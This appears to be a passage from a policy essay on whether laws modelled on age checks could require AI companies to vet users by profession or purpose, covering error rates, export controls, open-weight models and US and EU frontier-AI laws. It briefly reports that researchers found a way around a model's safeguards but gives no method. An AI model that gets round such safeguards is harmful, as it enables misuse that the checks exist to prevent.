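Wrongly accepting a user matters to the extent that the model makes extra harm possible. Someone who could get the same help elsewhere gains little from being accepted, so the case for strict checks is strongest for abilities that only a few restricted models have.

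The check in the example also rejects 101 legitimate users for each attacker it catches. That is worthwhile if the average attacker would do more than 101 times the harm of the average false rejection. But a false rejection in cybersecurity can harm people besides the rejected user, because a defender who cannot get help may leave a hospital's systems open to attack. A company can reduce this harm by sending flagged users to an earlier model or a quick human review instead of banning them.

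The assumed 99% is optimistic for a check on users' purpose. A regulator can hire 15-year-olds to test an age check, but cannot recruit a representative sample of real attackers. To show with 95% confidence that a check misses no more than 1% of malicious users, a tester would need to run it on about 300 of them without a miss. If one user in 10,000 is malicious, finding those 300 means identifying every malicious person among three million users, which would require the check that the tester is trying to evaluate.

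### Proposals and law

Proposals for customer checks in AI are modeled on the "know your customer" rules that require banks to establish who their clients are. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed such a scheme for companies that rent out the computing power used to train frontier models. The US Commerce Department proposed a related rule in January 2024. It would require American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trains a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Both proposals apply to people who train models and would not cover someone who asks a finished chatbot for an exploit.

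*Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 paper by Shaun Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, is closer to the trusted access schemes. It proposes "differential access", which would give defenders useful cyber capabilities before attackers get them. Companies would promote access to low-risk capabilities, manage access to riskier ones and deny access to the most dangerous by default, with exceptions for some defenders. The current tiers broadly follow this pattern.

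No law in force appears to generally require AI companies to check users' professions or purposes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google present their schemes as their own policies and cite no statute requiring them. The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to reduce serious risks. The accompanying code of practice mentions limiting access to vetted users as one possible measure, but the code is voluntary and companies can choose other measures. The US government helps review applicants for Anthropic's Specialized Access, but this is also part of the company's own scheme.

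The US government, however, briefly made access depend on nationality. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*.

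Anthropic had not collected nationality from all its users, although every passport records it, and the order left no time to start. The company's only safe default was to treat every user as a foreigner, which falsely rejected every eligible American. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need controls to establish users' nationality.

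The government lifted the order at the end of June, and Anthropic planned to begin restoring access on July 1, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*. ERP Today reports that, according to Anthropic, the government's concerns arose after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic trained a better classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases and does not depend on users' nationality.

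## Does the case for age checks extend to frontier AI?

A legislator might want to follow the example of age laws and require AI companies to vary their safeguards by age, profession or purpose. The argument for such a law has five premises:

1. The law can define the relevant fact about the user, and a company can check it.
2. Regulators can measure how often the check is wrong and limit the errors in advance.
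3. The check does not need to collect excessive data.
4. The law can reach whoever controls the safeguard.
5. Safeguards that vary by user do better than one standard for everyone.

Therefore, the law should require AI companies to vary their safeguards by user, and should state the result they must achieve.

All five premises have to hold for the same fact about the user. Age is easy to check and purpose predicts harm well, but a law cannot combine these advantages because they belong to different facts. A law is necessary only if companies would not do the job well enough without one, and the argument does not establish this.

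### Defining and checking the fact

Age laws have the advantage that everyone agrees what age is and governments record it. One objection is that age is only a rough guide to what legislators care about, since some 16-year-olds can cope with material that would upset many adults. Legislators accept this for alcohol and driving because a rough rule that companies can apply is more useful than a precise one they can't, and the same reasoning applies to chatbots.

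The case for age checks extends less well to checks on a user's profession. A law can define "registered pharmacist", and a company can look the person up in a register. But for security researchers, a legislator would have to list the private certificates that count, and that list would go out of date, just as the Texas list of age-check methods can. Registers are also national, while a chatbot may have users in a hundred countries.

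Purpose is easy enough to define, but an AI company has to judge it before its model answers. Burglary often differs from trespass only in what the intruder meant to do, and a court decides that after the event, with witnesses and evidence. The best reply to this problem is to ask for a document instead, such as a system owner's written permission for a security test or a biosafety committee's approval of an experiment. This would help with authorised work, but not with a novelist who asks how a poison works, because the novelist would have no such document.

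### Measuring and limiting errors

New York's limits on false acceptances show that a regulator can cap errors in age checks in advance. The limits depend on testers whose birth dates the certifier knows, so similar limits on other checks need some equivalent of a known birth date.

For licensed professions, a check could use entries in the professional register. A certifier could test the check on real pharmacists and people pretending to be pharmacists, and count how many of each group it misclassifies. That would measure how well the check detects false credentials, but not how many real pharmacists misuse their access.

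For purpose, there are three possible substitutes:

| Substitute | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Testers who play attackers and defenders | How often the check misjudges the actors | Real attackers may behave differently |
| Confirmed misuse | How many accepted users the company later catches | Omits everyone it does not catch |
| The model's answers to unvetted accounts | How often a stranger gets dangerous help | Does not show whether vetting accepts the right people |

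A test with actors has the same problem as New York's circumvention test, because the result depends on which attacks the testers stage. Counting confirmed misuse has a worse problem, because a company that never investigates its users can report no cases.

Testing the model's answers seems the most useful approach, because the regulator doesn't need to know what users intend. It can open ordinary accounts, send 300 dangerous requests and count the harmful answers. If there are none, the rate for similar requests is probably below 1%. A law could cap that rate even if nobody can measure how often vetting users fails. The law would also need to require a test with legitimate requests, or a company could comply by refusing every request.

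Any test result goes out of date as the model changes. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* states that the company regularly updates its detection methods, including classifiers, based on how people use its models. Suppose a company makes one change a week, and each change has a 2% chance of weakening a safeguard without anyone noticing. After a year, there is a 65% chance that at least one change has done so. The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, stresses the need to continuously assess whether safeguards work.

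The two parts of a user-level safeguard need testing at different intervals. A company can automate tests of the model's answers and run them after every change, and 300 requests a week would total fewer than 16,000 a year. Tests of the user check need real people, so once a year is more realistic, with an extra test when the company changes its vendor or cut-off. The company should also retest the model whenever somebody discovers a new way round its safeguards, because that can make even an unchanged model less safe.

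### Collecting no more data than necessary

The evidence on age checks is fairly encouraging. Critics can point to the Discord breach, but a law can reduce this risk by setting short deletion deadlines and requiring an option to prove age without uploading ID, such as a digital wallet.

Proof from a wallet that someone is a registered pharmacist would hide their identity less well than proof that they are over 18, because far fewer people are pharmacists. If a country has only 40 registered toxicologists, the subject and timing of a toxicologist's questions may be enough to identify the person asking. A broader category such as "health professional" would protect privacy better but would admit people with less need for the answers. The credential would also need an expiry date.

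Checking a user's purpose is hard to reconcile with data limits, because it requires continued monitoring, and conversations with a chatbot can reveal far more than a selfie. Companies could monitor only people who ask for extra access. That is fair to a bank's security team, which signs a contract and knows the terms. A law requiring such checks for everyone would be unfair, because companies would have to study ordinary users' conversations for signs of what they intend.

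### Reaching whoever controls the safeguard

Age laws have worked better against large companies than against small foreign ones, and most of Ofcom's fines remain unpaid. Enforcement may be easier in frontier AI because only a few large companies develop the best models. Open-weight models are harder to cover because their developers publish the files so that anyone can run and modify them. Once the files have spread, the developer is less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards, as Baptista (2026) explains in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*. Someone who runs the model on their own servers can leave out the age check.

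The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that two leading open models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025 (quoted in the newsletter Import AI, 2026). Vetting the users of a closed model may therefore delay unvetted attackers by only about half a year. That delay is valuable if defenders use it to fix their software, but it does not stop attackers permanently. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the institute warns that open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

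The Chinese company Moonshot has tried a safeguard that requires no user check. Before releasing its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
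| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, and an attacker who wants more help can download DeepSeek's model. But this safeguard collects no data, misclassifies nobody and remains in place after a download unless someone retrains the model. However, it weakens the model for defenders as well as attackers. Moonshot itself argues that open models help more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

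A law can regulate the developer of an open-weight model before release. In October 2026, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware, according to Baptista. After release, only whoever hosts the model can be required to check users.

Models that people can run themselves are a moderate problem for age checks. At four bits per parameter, a model with 3 trillion parameters takes up about 1.5 terabytes, nearly a hundred times the memory of a typical laptop, so most teenagers will use a website or app, and regulators can at least identify its operator. But romantic roleplay needs a much less capable model, and some of those do run on a laptop. The problem is serious for checks on a user's purpose, because one skilled attacker with rented servers can do a great deal of damage.

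### Different safeguards or one standard for everyone

Whether a check is better than a uniform rule depends on how much harm an ineligible user can do. Suppose 10,000 people make a request, and a check wrongly accepts 5% of ineligible users and wrongly rejects 10% of eligible ones. The table gives every loss in the same unit, the loss to one eligible user whom the company refuses. The best policy in each row is the one with the lowest total.

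| Request | Ineligible users | Harm from helping one | Help everyone | Refuse everyone | Check users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical roleplay | 2,000 minors | 0.1 | **200** | 8,000 | 810 |
| Romantic roleplay | 2,000 minors | 5 | 10,000 | 8,000 | **1,300** |
| Developing an exploit | 1 attacker | 20,000 | 20,000 | 9,999 | **2,000** |
| Making a pathogen | 1 attacker | 10 million | 10 million | **9,999** | 501,000 |

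The harms in these examples are invented, but the pattern is general. When the potential harm is mild, wrongly refusing 800 adults does more harm than the check prevents. When it is extreme, a 5% chance of helping the attacker is worse than refusing every legitimate user. In the pathogen example, a check would be better than a general refusal only if it missed fewer than about one attacker in 1,100. A contract with a supervised laboratory might achieve that, but a scheme open to the public probably would not.

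The calculation is biased in favor of checks because it leaves out the time they take, the privacy users lose, and the risk that rejected users move to less safe services. It also assumes that a company can identify attackers as accurately as minors. If the check missed half of the attackers, refusing everyone would be slightly better for exploits too.

### Results for age, profession and purpose

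| Premise | Age | Profession | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law can define the fact and a company can check it | Yes | Yes for licensed professions, poorly for others | Only through substitutes such as written permission |
| Regulators can measure and limit errors | Yes for face scans and IDs, with difficulty for age inference | Partly: false credentials, but not misuse | No, though they can test the model's answers |
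| The check need not collect excessive data | Yes, with deletion or a good wallet | Probably, if the category is broad | No, except for users who accept monitoring |
| The law can reach whoever controls the safeguard | Mostly, for large hosted services | Mostly, for hosted models | Poorly, since one attacker can use an open model |
| Varying safeguards does better than one standard | Yes for romance and sexual content, no for mild risks | Yes for useful work with limited dangers | Yes in theory, but only with an accurate check |

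The case for age checks extends to frontier AI where it matters that a model treats minors and adults differently. A similar case for checking professional licenses is plausible but largely untested, since no regulator has measured how well such a check works. The case does not extend to checking a user's purpose. Knowing the purpose would be very valuable, but a law cannot set an error limit for a check that nobody can test, and because attackers are rare, even a small error rate would wrongly flag many legitimate users.

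### Could existing frontier laws carry the duty?

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier AI. The texts are AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois text is an engrossed version of SB 315 from before the governor signed it. The main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. These developers must publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" and comply with it. None of the three texts requires a company to check anything about its users.

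The definition of catastrophic risk limits what these laws could do. It requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, so it excludes a chatbot that harms teenagers one at a time. The laws could cover trusted access for biology, because the definition includes expert-level help with a biological weapon. They mostly could not cover trusted access for cybersecurity, because a cyberattack counts only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This leaves out criminals who direct the model step by step, whom trusted access schemes exist largely to stop.

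The law can require user vetting indirectly, because a company that describes its vetting of biology users in its framework has to follow that description. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, and the New York and Illinois texts allow up to $3 million for repeated violations. But the company writes the framework, so it can limit its obligations by promising less, and it can change the framework later as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

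A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the act and may consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". The office could probably make companies publish how many people apply for access to biology models, how many they refuse and how much misuse they confirm, but it does not seem to have the power to make them vet users.

Illinois also requires yearly independent audits from January 1, 2028. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls it the first state to do so. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier version of California's bill required audits from 2030, but the final law did not. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as a "very light-touch approach". The Illinois law bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer must publish the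 report with redactions. The auditor assesses internal controls and whether the developer has substantially complied. The law does not require the auditor to measure how often a user check is wrong, so a check that refused most legitimate biologists could pass the audit.

The EU's AI Act has the broadest wording. Its duty to mitigate systemic risks includes those from the use of the model, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines these risks to include negative effects on public health and fundamental rights that can spread at scale, which might cover widespread harm to teenagers. But companies can largely choose their own safeguards. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* notes that the code's examples include filtering training data and staging access, so Moonshot's method and OpenAI's tiers could both count. The code's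 safety chapter also covers only models, not the systems built on them, so it doesn't apply to a company that builds a companion app on somebody else's model.

Each of the four laws could more easily require companies to report on user-level safeguards than to have them. An amendment to the American laws could require each company to state in its framework which safeguards depend on facts about the user, how it checks those facts, how often it gets them wrong and how a refused user can appeal. The chatbot laws in New York and California are better suited to rules about age, because they apply even when only one child is at risk.

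### Three rival designs

Moonshot's data removal is an example of uniform safeguards, which treat every user alike. The best argument for them is that a company cannot misclassify users it never classifies. They are also the only one of the three designs that works for a downloaded model. Ambrose takes a partly similar position on chatbots for children, opposing age checks for all users and preferring safeguards against documented harms, though with an optional child flag. Ambrose also warns that nearly 100 state bills on chatbots could create a patchwork of rules. Uniform safeguards make compliance simpler, but they also restrict legitimate users, who lose more as models become more useful for the work the safeguards block.

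OpenAI, Anthropic and Google voluntarily run trusted access schemes. The best argument for keeping these schemes voluntary is that companies can act quickly. A company can create a restricted tier within weeks of discovering that a model is good at finding software flaws, and relax it once open models can do the same. A statute that fixed the tiers would soon restrict abilities that anyone could get by downloading an open model. A company can also use its judgement about an unusual applicant whom a legal list of credentials might exclude. But refused applicants have few rights, outsiders cannot see how often the companies decide wrongly, and a competitor can attract customers by vetting less.

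The Knight-Georgetown Institute makes the best case for a legal duty with audits and appeals, although it writes about age, not AI users' professions. It praises New York for combining several forms of accountability. Companies monitor their own checks, accredited bodies certify them, users can challenge mistakes, and outsiders' reports of new ways around a check can trigger an investigation. The role for outsiders would suit AI particularly well, since Amazon researchers found the way around Anthropic's safeguards in June. This design also gives wrongly refused users a remedy that does not depend on the company's goodwill. Its weakness is that certification needs an error rate, and so far that can be reliably measured only for age checks.

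Legislators can use different designs for different risks. Uniform safeguards are best for behaviour no user needs, such as encouraging suicide, and for help so dangerous that no public check is accurate enough. A legal duty to check users, with limits on errors, suits age restrictions. Where access depends on profession or purpose, companies could decide whom to accept while the law regulates the procedure, for example by requiring reasons for refusals, a deadline for appeals and published totals. An auditor can verify that a company met a 14-day appeal deadline even if nobody can verify the applicant's intentions.
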